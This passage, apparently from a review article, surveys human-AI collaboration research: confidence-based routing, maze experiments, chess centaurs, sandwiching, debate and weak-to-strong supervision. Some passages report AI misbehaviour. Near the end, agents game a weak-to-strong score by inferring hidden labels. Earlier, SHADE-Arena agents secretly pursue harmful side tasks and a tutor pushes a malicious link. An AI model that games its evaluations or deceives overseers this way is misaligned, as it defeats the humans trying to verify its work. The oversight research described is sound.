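These error rates are very different from the 6% in Anthropic's trial, but the tasks were not comparable. Ma and colleagues chose a problem that the agent got wrong by default, used an older model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and recruited mostly people from other fields. The 30-minute limit also meant that participants who explored the data had less time to finish. The careful participants might have finished too if they had been given several days, as applicants for the job were.

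The study also doesn't show that delegation caused the lack of understanding. People who already understood the problem may have been more willing to do parts of it themselves. The coin flips in Anthropic's trial rule out this kind of explanation. The study presents its findings as hypotheses for larger studies to test.

Both studies nevertheless found that people's accounts were a poor guide to the agent's role. Before the session, Ma and colleagues asked participants how involved they usually stayed when working with an agent. Seven of the 12 less expert participants reported more involvement than the researchers then observed, and none reported less. Those who trusted AI more were more confident in their results, although their work was no better.

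Participants then reviewed a flawed analysis without AI help, and 70% noticed that it wrongly left out everyone who had not adopted the tool being studied. But nobody noticed that its text discussed a negative correlation when the numbers showed almost no correlation. To find that error, they would have had to check the written conclusion against the results.

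## Dividing the work when one partner is ahead

In most experiments so far, a person and a model worked on the same task and the person gave the final answer. When the model is clearly better, this can make the pair less accurate than the model alone, as happened in most of the clinical trials. The alternative, called routing, is to divide the work by giving each task to whichever partner is more likely to get it right. This requires knowing in advance which partner that is.

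*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested routing with GPT-5-mini, a smaller version of OpenAI's GPT-5, on questions from eight benchmarks. The questions covered knowledge and reasoning, fact-finding, long documents and spotting deception. For the deception questions, participants read a record of an AI assistant at work and decided whether its behaviour was suspicious.

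The 420 participants were paid online workers, not experts. They could search the web and consult other AI tools, as long as they did not rely entirely on AI. At least three people answered each question, and the researchers took the most common answer. On the 952 test questions, people got 49.9% right and the model got 68.9%.

### Routing by confidence

The method uses the model's own confidence to decide whose answer to keep.

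1. The model answers each question 20 times and states its confidence each time, from 0 to 1. The researchers keep its most common answer and average the confidence of the replies that gave it.
2. They use a separate set of questions to turn stated confidence into a realistic probability. If the model is right on only 70% of the questions where it states 0.9, then 0.9 becomes 0.7.
3. On the same separate set, they look for the cut-off that gives the highest combined accuracy.
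4. On each test question, they keep the model's answer if its confidence reaches the cut-off, and use the people's answer if it does not.

Xu and colleagues also tried versions that accounted for how confident the people were. The best versions reached 69.3% accuracy, with four more right answers out of 952 than the model got alone. The study was far too small to distinguish a gain of that size from chance.

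Much more was possible in principle. The table divides the test questions by who got them right.

| Who was right | Questions | Share | Model's average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 390 | 41.0% | 0.81 |
| Only the model | 266 | 27.9% | 0.77 |
| Only the people | 85 | 8.9% | 0.65 |
| Neither | 211 | 22.2% | 0.52 |

The model alone scored 68.9%. People correctly answered a further 8.9% of the questions that the model got wrong (the complementarity region). Perfect routing would have sent those questions to people and the rest to the model, for a score of 77.8%. Routing by confidence achieved less than a twentieth of that 8.9-point gain.

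### Why confidence missed the useful questions

Handing questions to people was risky because, for each question that only people got right, there were about three that only the model got right. The cut-offs for handing questions over therefore had to be strict, and the model kept between 93% and 99% of questions. People received only 9 of the 85 questions in the complementarity region, where they were right and the model was wrong. Since the net gain was four questions, people must also have received about five that only the model got right.

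A lower confidence score means the model is more likely to be wrong, but not that a person is more likely to be right. The model was least confident about questions that nobody could answer. It was fairly confident about most of the questions in the complementarity region, and the 76 that were left to the model had an average confidence of 0.70. Even a cut-off chosen using the test answers would have reached only 69.5%.

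The model's confidence was least useful on deception questions, where people could have helped most. These questions made up a fifth of the test but a third of the complementarity region. The model was about as confident on them when wrong as when right, so no cut-off could separate its errors from its correct answers. SHADE-Arena, one of the deception benchmarks, contains records of AI agents that sometimes secretly carry out a harmful task while doing their assigned work. Perfect routing would have added 22 points there, but routing by confidence added none.

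The two partners seemed to fail in different ways. In conversations where an assistant had a hidden goal, people noticed when it was trying to get someone's email address, while the model noticed suspicious links. In fact-finding, people did well on questions that needed a single search, and the model was better at questions that linked several facts. The type of question might therefore be a better guide than confidence for dividing the work.

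### An earlier study with larger gains

Routing had worked better in *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025). Participants judged whether 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models were accurate, and so did an AI fact-checker that searched the web. These participants were also online workers, not selected for fact-checking skill. By majority vote they got 80.6% right, and the AI got 87.7%, a gap of 7.1 points rather than 19.

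The AI judged each sentence 50 times, and its confidence was the share of judgements that agreed with the most common one. When people took over the 280 sentences with a confidence of 0.62 or less, accuracy rose to 89.3%, a statistically significant gain of 1.6 percentage points over the AI alone.

A short formula helps to explain why this study found a larger gain:

gain over the model = share of questions given to people × (people's accuracy on them − model's accuracy on them)

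On the 280 sentences, which were 14.6% of the total, people scored 71.3% and the AI 60.5%, so the gain was 14.6% × 10.8 points, or 1.6 points. Xu and colleagues also picked out the questions on which GPT-5-mini was least confident, and 122 of these were in the test set, or 12.8% of it. People scored 35.2% on them and the model 37.7%, so giving them all to people would have lowered accuracy by 12.8% × 2.5 points, or 0.3 points.

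People in the factuality study still did fairly well where the AI was unsure, while people in the later study struggled with the same questions as the model. This may be because anyone can check a fact with a web search, whereas the later study included graduate-level science and other questions that need specialist knowledge. Experts might have done much better on those, so the result provides little evidence of how much an expert could add.

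Jain and colleagues chose their cut-off using the same sentences on which they measured accuracy, so their reported gain is probably slightly too large. But a range of other cut-offs also gave higher accuracy than the AI alone, so the gain does not depend on that particular cut-off.

They also tested nine ways of helping people with sentences the AI was unsure about. Only one raised accuracy significantly, from 69.3% to 73.3% for individual answers. It showed people the AI's search results and quotations from its sources, but not its reasoning or verdict. People did better with this evidence when the AI's verdict was right and no worse when it was wrong. When they also saw the reasoning and verdict, they did better still when the AI was right but significantly worse when it was wrong.

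People who saw the evidence reached 84.5% accuracy on the 280 sentences by majority vote, which brought the overall score to 91.3%. Practice may explain some of this, because people from the earlier rounds could take part again. In a later round, when participants were better at the task, the evidence no longer helped, and seeing the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate.

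### Routing between near-equals

If the skill gap were the main obstacle, routing should work well between partners of comparable skill. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 416 online workers and 3,957 questions related to AI safety. People scored 62.5% by majority vote, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet scored 65.3%. The scores were close partly because the researchers had looked for benchmarks that were hard for models.

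The people alone were right on 12.7% of questions, and the model alone on 15.5%. The complementarity region was larger than in the study with GPT-5-mini, and involving people would do harm on far fewer questions. Perfect routing would have scored 78.0%.

In practice, routing still did worse on average than the better partner alone. Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of benchmark, confidence measure and type of help, using either Sonnet or Google's Gemini. Even when they picked the best routing rule for each combination after seeing the results, the average score was 0.3 points lower. A smaller skill gap leaves more to gain from routing, but achieving that gain still requires identifying the right questions to route.

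They also had a language model decide who should answer each question according to its type, following written rules based on the patterns from the GPT-5-mini study. On average, this scored about one point lower than the AI alone, a difference that could easily be due to chance. It did better than the AI at detecting lies and worse on questions about different cultures. The rules, which included sending simple fact-finding questions to people, apparently did not work well on new material.

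### Helping people with the hardest questions

Another approach is to help people do better on the questions they receive. Xu and colleagues tried two kinds of help on the 122 test questions GPT-5-mini was least confident about.

| Who answered | Individual answers right | Majority answers right |
|---|---|---|
| People without this help | 28.4% | 35.2% |
| People shown the model's two likeliest answers | 38.3% | 38.5% |
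| People and model, with the question split into parts | 26.3% | 29.5% |
| Model alone | 37.7% | 37.7% |

Seeing the model's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation, raised individual accuracy by ten points, to just above the model's score. The majority vote got only four more questions right and beat the model by one.

Most of the improvement came from people accepting good suggestions. Individual accuracy rose by 17.4 points on questions the model answered correctly. It rose by only 5.3 points on questions the model got wrong, which was not statistically significant, so the help did little to get people to correct the model's mistakes. Even when the model's main answer was wrong, people adopted a suggestion 61% of the time.

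Suggestions helped most with long documents, where they showed people what to look for. They hurt performance on some tedious problems, such as long chains of true-or-false statements. A careful person could solve these alone, but people seem to have used the suggestion as a shortcut. In fact-finding, the accuracy of the majority vote fell from 45% to 30%, though on only 20 questions. Reduced effort is a plausible cause, since *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) found that people in an online fact-checking experiment tried less hard when they saw a confident AI prediction.

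Shi and colleagues found a clearer loss when they showed people three possible answers in random order. On questions that Sonnet got wrong, the majority vote was right 36.7% of the time without help and 20.6% with it. They did not assign people to the two conditions at random, so differences between the groups may explain part of the drop. If the drop is real, it matters for routing, because those are the questions where people are most useful.

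In the other kind of help, GPT-5-mini split each question into smaller ones, about nine on average, and answered each one. People had to answer those where its confidence was below 0.8, roughly a fifth of the total. The model then combined all the answers into one.

Splitting these questions into parts lowered human accuracy in Xu and colleagues' results, although they write in their introduction that both kinds of help improved it. Splitting did help with fact-finding, where each part was a separate search and the majority vote's accuracy rose from 45% to 55%. Accuracy on long documents also rose, from 37.5% to 62.5%, but the model answered nearly every part itself and scored 62.5% alone.

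When the model split questions about deception into parts, all 17 answers were wrong, although guessing would have got about half of these yes-or-no questions right. In one conversation, an AI tutor tried to get the user to click on a malicious link. The model split the problem into ten questions about gardening, the topic of the conversation, and never asked whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously. On graduate-level science, splitting reduced accuracy from 50% to 8% (one right answer out of 12). Those problems often required several pieces of expert knowledge at once, and sometimes the model answered every part confidently and still reached the wrong conclusion.

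### When a model should involve a human

In these studies, the researchers set the rules for which questions people received. An AI agent often has to decide for itself when to involve someone. *Who Takes the Lead?* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows why judging an agent by how often it involves someone can be misleading.

In one experiment, a language model and a person played a maze game together. Each controlled one figure, and the team won if either figure reached the exit within ten turns. Only one figure could move per turn. On each turn, the model either moved its own figure or gave the turn to the human, with or without suggesting a direction. The model received a description of the whole maze, while the human saw only the area around their own figure.

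The starting positions determined who had the advantage. Either the model was five steps from the exit and the human seven, or the reverse, or both were five steps away. The researchers never told the model who was closer, but it could work this out from the maze.

Before the team games, each model solved 50 mazes alone. The table shows how many it finished within ten turns and how often it let the human go first in a team game.

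| Model | Mazes finished alone | Involved human, model closer | Involved human, equal distance | Involved human, human closer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.6 Sol | 100% | 0% | 0% | 82.5% |
| Command A+ | 100% | 5% | 2.5% | 77.5% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 98% | 0% | 0% | 82.5% |
| Command R | 22% | 30% | 55% | 42.5% |

Moving one figure doesn't bring the other closer to the exit. If the model is five steps away and the human seven, the team can finish in five turns only if the model takes all of them. Any turn given to the human is wasted, so the best rate of involvement is zero. If the human is closer, the best rate is 100%. If they are equally far away, either figure can reach the exit in the same number of turns, but moving the model's figure is safer because the model can see the whole maze.

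Across all three starting positions, GPT 5.6 Sol gave the human the first turn in 27.5% of games and Command R in 42.5%. Involvement alone is a misleading measure of collaboration here, because GPT 5.6 Sol's teams finished every game and Command R's finished only 28%. Command R did not involve the human more often when the human was closer, and fewer than half of the directions it proposed in team games led towards the exit.

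Choosing the right partner did not guarantee a good result. Command A+ usually involved the human when the human was closer, but its teams finished only 87.5% of those games. It still spent almost a quarter of its turns on its own figure, and some of its directions were wrong.

The study is small and the results are only descriptive. The four human players all helped write the paper, so they knew what it was testing. They played 480 games, 40 for each combination of model and starting position. With only four models, one much weaker than the rest, the study cannot show that greater skill causes a model to involve people more selectively. Li and colleagues did not measure how well the humans solved mazes alone, so the study gives no estimate of synergy.

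The human's advantage in the maze was also unusually easy to recognise, because a capable model could count the steps on both routes to find who was closer. With a medical case or a suspicious transcript, the model would have to judge whether a particular person has information it lacks, and its confidence in its own answer is a poor guide to that.

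## Whether results from near-equals hold for more capable systems

The studies so far differ in who took part, how skilled the partners were, and whether the task had a right answer. The table compares the main ones.

| Study | People | Solo scores | Together | Right answer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bahrami and colleagues, faint targets | Pairs of people, no AI | Weaker member more than half as sensitive as the stronger | Better than the stronger member | Yes |
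| Campagner and colleagues, seven clinical studies | Clinicians; no language models, and five simulated AI systems | 1 to 11 points apart | Synergy in three of seven | Yes |
| ALLIANCE, rheumatology | 82 physicians | Physicians 35.0%, AI 33.3% | 33.3% | Yes |
| ChatBench with GPT-4o | Crowdworkers | People 58%, model 87% | 78% | Yes |
| ChatBench with Llama | Crowdworkers | People 61%, model 64% | 69% to 73% | Yes |
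| METR's first trial | 16 expert programmers | AI alone not measured | 19% more time with AI | No single one |
| CheckMate | Mathematicians and students | Not measured | Ratings of replies only | Yes |
| Farm advisory trial | 50 analysts | No score possible | Agent's opinion shifted choices by 72 points | No |
| Xu and colleagues, routing | 420 online workers | People 49.9%, model 68.9% | 69.3% | Yes |
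| Li and colleagues, maze | Four of the paper's authors | Models 22% to 100%, people not measured | 28% of games finished with Command R, 100% with GPT 5.6 Sol | Yes |

Pairs with similar solo scores showed the clearest gains over either partner alone. In studies that recorded individual decisions, the result depended on how the partners settled their disagreements. The evidence about experts is incomplete. Some studies included clinicians, programmers, mathematicians or analysts, but only the clinical ones measured both partners alone. ALLIANCE is the only study in the table that combines trained professionals, a language model and comparable skill, and it found no synergy.

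Applying these results to an expert working with a much stronger model therefore requires two extrapolations. The first is from crowdworkers, image classifiers and simulated advice to experts working with language models. The second, called transfer, is from a model about as skilled as the expert to a more capable one.

### What might carry over

A study of near-equals can measure the gain from collaboration, rank models as partners, and identify working methods that helped.

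The size of the gain is the finding least likely to carry over to more capable models. A formula that Steyvers and colleagues derived for the best possible combination of two judgements shows why. Suppose a person answers 75% of two-option questions correctly, and their errors have a correlation of 0.4 with the model's, about what the researchers found between people and image classifiers. The table shows what happens if the model improves while the person's accuracy and the correlation stay the same.

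| Model alone | Best possible combination | Largest possible synergy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 79.0% | +4.0 |
| 80% | 82.1% | +2.1 |
| 85% | 85.9% | +0.9 |
| 90% | 90.2% | +0.2 |
| 95% | 95.0% | 0.0 |

About half the possible gain disappears once the model leads by five points, and a real person would fall short of these figures. Augmentation, the improvement over the person working alone, instead rises as the model's lead grows. Someone who accepts every answer from the 95% model gains 20 points over working alone. A series of studies without a model-alone arm could therefore report growing benefits from collaboration while the person's own contribution fell to zero.

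The calculation treats all questions alike, but a person who is reliably better on one recognisable type of question could still contribute, however strong the model is on the rest.

Rankings of models have a better chance of carrying over, at least when the models differ widely in ability. ChatBench's participants did better with GPT-4o than with the weaker Llama, in line with the models' solo scores. In CollabSkill, where the agents were close in ability, their ranking when paired with workers was the reverse of their solo ranking, and neither ranking was secure. What makes a good partner may also change as the gap between model and human grows. A near-equal model helps partly by making its mistakes easy to spot, whereas a much stronger one helps mostly by communicating its correct answer. Rankings based on people's ratings are even less likely to carry over, because people in one experiment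 preferred partners that performed about as well as they did.

Methods for working together look more promising, since some make sense whichever partner is stronger. An expert can record an opinion before seeing the model's, or look at the model's sources before its answer. But methods that rely on knowing where a particular model fails may not carry over to a stronger one. Routing rules based on results with GPT-5-mini did not help on average when Shi and colleagues applied them to other models. Moving from a near-equal to a far more capable system is a much bigger change.

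### The premises behind transfer

The argument for applying results from near-equals to more capable models is that people and models can collaborate well without being equally skilled. It assumes that the human still knows things the model does not and can tell when to override it, and that the model behaves as it did when the two were evenly matched.

**The human may still know something useful** even when the model is much more capable. In the study by Xu and colleagues, the model was 19 points ahead overall, but people were right and the model wrong on 8.9% of the questions. METR's programmers had unwritten knowledge about their projects that the AI lacked.

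The main objection is that people can give the model such knowledge, which removes the expert's advantage. A programmer can write down a project's conventions, and a doctor can paste a patient's history into the chat. But people can only write down what they realise is relevant, and facts about a client or a patient keep changing. The premise should therefore hold longer in work that depends on new and local facts than in work that depends on general knowledge.

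A human's advantage can come from what they are in a position to do rather than what they know. In the maze, the model saw everything the human saw and more, but the human's moves were still valuable when the human's figure was closer to the exit. A doctor who can examine a patient has a similar advantage over a model that can only read the notes.

The premise that the human can tell when to override is weaker, because the same skill at spotting errors can improve results with one model and worsen them with a better one. Suppose a person and a model disagree on 100 two-option questions, and the person overrides the model in 60% of the cases where it is wrong and 20% of the cases where it is right.

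| Model wrong in | Good overrides | Bad overrides | Effect on the model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 of 100 disagreements | 30 | 10 | +20 right answers |
| 25 of 100 disagreements | 15 | 15 | 0 |
| 10 of 100 disagreements | 6 | 18 | −12 right answers |

In every row, the person is equally good at telling the model's right answers from its wrong ones. As the model improves, the person has to override it less often or choose better when to override it, or they will make the results worse. This fits the average loss Vaccaro and colleagues found when the AI was the stronger partner.

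Berger and colleagues found that people can adjust when they have informative signals. Experts often get no such signals, or get them months later. After finishing all their tasks, the programmers in METR's study still believed that AI had saved them time.

A more capable model usually comes with new training, a new interface and new kinds of error, so it may not behave like the model that was tested with experts of similar skill. Between METR's two trials, for example, many programmers switched from an assistant inside a code editor to agents that worked on their own.

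A model's behaviour can also affect people's choices when its skill stays the same. This happened in the farm advisory trial and the experiment with hidden aims when the AI was given different instructions. A more capable model might mislead people more effectively. Studies of near-equals are a poor test of this risk, because a person of similar skill can often check the model's work.

### Human–computer chess teams

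Chess is the best-documented field in which machines went from near-equal to far ahead while people continued to compete alongside them. It also has a precise scale of skill. Chess players have Elo ratings, which predict results with the formula

expected share of points = 1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − own rating) / 400))

A win is worth one point and a draw half a point. Players with equal ratings each expect 50% of the points, and a player rated 400 points below an opponent expects 9%.

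People and chess computers were near-equals only briefly. Garry Kasparov, world champion for much of that time, writes in a passage quoted in *Kasparov on Human and Machine Chess* (2010) that matches between them were interesting for only about ten years, because computers were too weak before 1994 and too strong after 2004.

In 1998, Kasparov played Veselin Topalov in León, Spain, in the first match of what Kasparov called Advanced Chess, in which each player could consult a computer during the games. The match ended 3–3, although Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 at rapid chess without computers a month earlier. Kasparov said the computers had cancelled out his advantage in calculating tactics. Six games are weak evidence, but ChatBench showed a similar pattern, with the least able participants gaining most from the model.

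A 2005 online "freestyle" tournament allowed any help, from computers to other players. With four teams left, ChessBase's *Scintillating chess in the PAL-CSS Freestyle tournament* (2005) tentatively concluded that a grandmaster with a computer was the strongest chess player on the planet. Four days later, ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) reported that two amateurs had won the final 2.5–1.5 against a grandmaster working with a colleague rated above 2600. The amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, were rated 1685 and 1398. By the Elo formula, a player rated 1685 would expect to score about half a percent of the points against one rated 2600.

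Cramton and Stephen used three ordinary computers and four chess engines, which analyse positions and suggest moves. They also finished ahead of Hydra, a purpose-built chess supercomputer. Kasparov later attributed their success to a better process for working with the machines, which made up for weaker play and hardware. This gives some support to the idea that collaboration is partly a separate skill, though they won the four-game final by one point, so luck may also have contributed.

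Two years later, engines playing alone had caught up with many teams. *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament* (Nickel, 2007) describes the sixth event in the series, in which about half of the 112 participants let their engine play automatically. Mission Control, an engine running unaided on 32 processors, won the main stage with 6.5 points out of 8. Five of the ten qualifiers for the final used only an engine, and five were "centaurs", meaning that a person helped choose the moves. The two groups both averaged 5.8 points. No grandmaster qualified, and an entrant called ZackS, the name of the 2005 winners, came 54th.

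A human-led team nevertheless won the final. According to *Rajlich wins Sixth PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament* (Nickel, 2007), the winners were Vasik Rajlich, who had written the engine that Mission Control ran, and Iweta Rajlich, an expert on one of the standard openings. Mission Control came sixth. Nickel had predicted before the final that it would do worse once its opponents could prepare for it. The useful human contribution had probably shifted from finding good moves to preparing openings and knowing where an engine was likely to go wrong.

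Human-led chess teams remained competitive for years after computers became better than people at the game. *Intagrand wins the Freestyle Battle 2014* (Nickel, 2014) describes a two-month event with 30 entrants, which Anson Williams and a team of helpers won by a point. This was ten years after the date Kasparov gave for the end of interesting matches between people and computers. One team's victory does not show that adding a person helped on average, but it does suggest that some people could still contribute long after the computer had become the better player.

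Chess engines are now much stronger. In 2025, one beat Hikaru Nakamura, then ranked second in the world, 14–2 in online blitz despite starting each game without a knight, according to The Spectator Australia's *Man and machine* (2025).

In correspondence chess, where players have days to think about each move, wins have become rarer now that everyone has such an engine. *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, a player's account of the change, recalls that Hans Berliner won the fifth world championship with 12 more wins than losses. In the 32nd championship, where the rules allowed engines, only the last-placed player won or lost more than two games, according to *USA's Jon Edwards is 32nd World Correspondence Chess Champio*, a forum discussion of the result.

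So many draws could mean that people no longer add anything to their engines' play. They could also mean that the engines rarely lose to anyone, in which case a small human contribution would not show up in the results. Unlike much expert work, chess limits how far better play can improve results, because a win is the best possible result and careful play by both sides usually leads to a draw.

Other differences make collaboration harder in chess than in most jobs. Both partners see the whole board, so the person has no private information, and the aim is fixed, whereas an analyst or an architect has to work out what the client wants. In other ways, collaboration is easier in chess. Players find out the result after every game and can spend years learning when to overrule a program. An engine also gives a move and a numerical evaluation, with no fluent argument for them. The chess record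 therefore supports the idea that good working methods can stay useful after a system surpasses its human partner, but it cannot show how long they would do so in medicine or research.

### Sandwiching

Chess players can judge a method by the games it wins, but people who work with a model on questions beyond their own knowledge usually have no such check. This is the problem of scalable oversight, or supervising AI systems that may be better at the task than their supervisors.

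In 2021, Ajeya Cotra proposed a way to use existing models to study how people could get reliable work from a model more capable than any human. Researchers choose a task on which the model is more capable than novices but less capable than experts, so its ability is "sandwiched" between theirs. The novices try to get reliable work from the model without the experts' help, and the experts then check how well they did. For example, people with no medical training might try to make a model give only sound medical advice, and doctors would judge the advice. The novices are in the position everyone would be in with a model more capable than any human, but the experts can still find their mistakes.

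Bowman, Hyun and colleagues ran a simplified version in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022). Participants could chat with an early Anthropic model while answering multiple-choice questions. Some questions came from MMLU, a collection of school, university and professional exam questions. Others came from QuALITY, which tests comprehension of stories of about 5,000 words, and for these participants had five minutes, too little time to read the whole story. The study used known correct answers instead of expert judges.

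| Test | People alone | Model alone | Model with its best solo method | Together | Experts (published estimates) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 57.2% | 57.2% | 65.6% | 75.4% | 90.0% |
| QuALITY | 48.6% | 59.2% | 66.9% | 76.8% | 93.5% |

The best solo method had the model write 20 separate chains of reasoning for each question and use the one that a separate scoring model rated highest. Against this stronger baseline, synergy was about +10 points on both tests. On MMLU, people and the model had identical scores when the model answered directly, so the MMLU half of this well-known experiment on overseeing stronger models was close to a study of near-equals.

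The study was also very small, with five participants in each test. The researchers excluded one from each because they had outscored the model alone, with 84% and 89%. This kept the participants' scores below the model's, as the design requires, but it also removed the people least likely to benefit. The remaining participants saw the correct answer after every question, which helped them learn which ways of questioning the model worked. A supervisor of a more capable model would lack those answers.

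Participants became too confident. On 84 of the 100 MMLU questions, the group's combined answer had the maximum confidence of 99%, but only 81% of those answers were right. Some participants accepted false claims that sounded plausible because they did not know enough to check them.

Some of the participants' methods might carry over to more capable models better than others. On MMLU, participants learned to trust the model's facts and distrust its arithmetic, a rule that no longer fits the best models. They also asked about each answer option in a separate conversation to see whether the model contradicted itself, which exposes errors only if the model is inconsistent when it is wrong. For the stories, they asked for a quotation and then looked it up. That check works however capable the model is, as long as a source exists. Bowman and colleagues did not think their results justified relying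 on plain conversation to oversee more capable systems.

Sandwiching has since become the main way to test oversight methods, according to the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*. Several later experiments replaced open conversation with debate, in which two models argue for opposite answers and a person decides between them. Each model is meant to point out errors in the other's argument that the person would miss. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman et al., 2025), people judged claims about COVID-19 and climate change. Debate improved their accuracy by 4% to 10% compared with hearing from a single AI adviser.

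*NYU code debates update postmortem* describes a more ambitious attempt. People with no programming experience had to work out what a piece of code would output, with help from either models that debated each other or a single model that argued for one answer. The single model argued for the wrong answer half the time. The researchers dropped this version of the project after two pilots. Judging code one cannot read is very different from judging claims in the news, so success at one is weak evidence of success at the other.

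A correct verdict can also hide a weakness in the method. *When does debate help a weak judge?* recommends checking whether a judge uses a critique to verify the point or merely takes the critic's word for it. A judge who takes the critic's word will do well as long as the critic is right and honest. If a more capable critic is wrong or dishonest, the method will fail despite good results in earlier tests.

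Sandwiching also needs experts who agree with one another. Anthropic built a benchmark called TASTE from experienced researchers' preferences between pairs of AI safety research proposals. Anthropic estimates that other researchers agree with the benchmark's labels only 77% of the time. If experts disagree that often about which work is better, an experimenter can hardly tell whether novices have reached an expert standard.

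### A weak model in place of the person

Experiments with people are slow, and pairing a model with a person of comparable skill becomes impossible once the model surpasses the available experts. Some researchers therefore have a weak model stand in for the person and supervise a stronger one. They can choose the gap in skill between the two models, and they know the correct answers.

In weak-to-strong supervision, the weak model labels examples and the strong model trains on those labels, including the wrong ones. Researchers then ask how much of the strong model's ability the weak teacher has managed to bring out:

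performance gap recovered = (strong model's score after weak teaching − weak model's score) / (strong model's score after training on correct answers − weak model's score)

In a hypothetical example, the weak model scores 60, and the strong model scores 80 after training on correct answers but 75 after learning from the weak model. The recovered share is (75 − 60) / (80 − 60), or 0.75. A share of 0 means that the strong model does no better than the weak model.

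Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes a study in which AI agents looked for better ways to do this. The teacher and the student were small open models, with about 0.5 billion and 4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Their task was to predict which of two chat replies people would prefer. Two human researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and recovered 0.23 of the gap. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, which shared their findings, reached 0.97 after another five days. The copies worked for a total of 800 hours, which cost about $18,000.

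The best method also recovered 0.94 of the gap on mathematics and 0.47 on code. Another strong method worked on mathematics but made the results on code worse. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, the full report by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, also describes a test on Claude Sonnet 4, a far larger model. A method that had recovered 0.78 of the gap between the small models improved the larger model's score by half a point, which could have been due to chance. The researchers suspect that they had not found the right way to apply it, but the result from weaker systems did not hold for a stronger one in this direct test.

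The agents also tried to cheat. One used the most common answer to each mathematics problem and ignored the teacher. Others changed one prediction at a time and inferred the correct label from the change in score. The researchers had not foreseen any of these tricks but caught and disqualified them.

In this part of the study, real people supervised agents that outperformed them, and the results offer some support for the claim that checking work can remain easier than doing it. Wen and colleagues found that understanding and verifying the agents' ideas took far less time than coming up with ideas themselves would have. They expect checking to get harder if agents learn to pursue high scores regardless of whether people can follow their methods. A follow-up by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, applied the approach to ten problems, such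 as deception and flattery, but these too were problems that existing benchmarks could score.

Using a weak model in place of an expert leaves out most of what the earlier studies measured. The weak model only supplies labels, so there is no joint result from which to calculate synergy. It cannot ask follow-up questions, grow tired, or give way to a confident argument, and it lacks an expert's knowledge of a particular patient or project. The strong model was also not trying to mislead its teacher. Weak-to-strong experiments can show whether a strong model learns useful information despite its teacher's mistakes, but not how a person would behave with a more capable partner.

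Researchers can also use models in place of people to estimate how oversight weakens as the capability gap grows. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) uses Elo-style ratings to study chains in which weaker systems oversee stronger ones. In its numerical examples, oversight succeeded less than 52% of the time when the overseen system was 400 points stronger than the first overseer, and less often with larger gaps. People might do better or worse than the models in those examples, but the gap would probably affect them too.

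### How long comparable skill lasts

The period of near-equality lasted about ten years in chess, but it may last less than a year in some research tasks. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) compared language models with 24 experts on eight open-ended problems in AI research, such as choosing data to train a model on. The experts had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford.

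The benchmark tests how well someone designs experiments and interprets the results. To keep programming skill out of the comparison, both experts and models described their experiments to the same coding agent, which ran them and reported back. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one graphics processor. At least two experts attempted each problem, and the best attempt set the human baseline. The main measure is

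compute multiplier = computing time the expert needed to reach a score / computing time the model needed to reach the same score

A model that needs 10 hours to match what the expert achieved in 20 has a multiplier of 2. The table also gives final scores on a scale where 0 is a deliberately weak solution and 1 is the best expert's result.

| Model | Compute multiplier | 95% interval | Final score |
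|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.12 | 0.05 to 0.24 | 0.37 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.84 | 0.45 to 1.78 | 1.01 |
| Claude Opus 5.0 | 1.29 | 0.69 to 2.33 | 1.11 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 | 1.15 to 4.37 | 1.14 |

Since December 2025, the multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every 3.0 months (95% interval 1.7 to 5.0). Before that, it doubled every 14 months. If comparable skill means a multiplier between one half and two, successive models cross that range in two doublings, which takes about six months at the recent rate and would have taken more than two years at the earlier one.

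Final scores have doubled only every 14.6 months, and Opus 5.5 finished just 14% above the expert baseline. But the model reaches an expert's result much sooner than the expert does, so whether the two still have comparable skill depends on whether speed or the quality of the final result matters more. The model is also cheaper, averaging $282 per attempt against $9,123 for an expert, including the expert's pay.

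Each task came with a quick and reliable score, which suited the models. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four tasks, Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With so few tasks, that drop could be due to chance, and the experts never faced the harder version. However, the baseline came from the best expert on each problem, so the models probably passed a typical expert earlier.

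Experts also kept an advantage in telling real improvements from random variation. The strongest of them began by measuring how much results varied when they repeated the same experiment, and later dismissed any improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1, one of the other leading models, rarely repeated experiments to check this. An expert working with such a model might therefore help most by deciding which results are real. TasteVal did not test any pairs and barred experts from using AI to design or interpret their experiments, so it cannot show whether this would produce synergy.

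Joint-task studies can't easily keep up with changes this fast. If a trial takes a year from recruitment to publication and the multiplier keeps doubling every three months, the leading model's multiplier will be 16 times as large at the end as at the start. The trial by Everett and colleagues, published in 2026, tested GPT-4, which was released in 2023. Human baselines may also become harder to collect, as METR found when programmers withheld tasks they did not want to do without AI.

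None of the studies in the opening table followed the same experts as their AI partner went from slightly behind them to clearly ahead. Researchers could study this change with existing models by randomly assigning experts to older and newer models on the same tasks, as METR's pilot did with two models, and adding solo baselines for both partners. The results would show how large the skill gap must be before synergy disappears, and whether the methods that worked with the older models still help with the newer ones.
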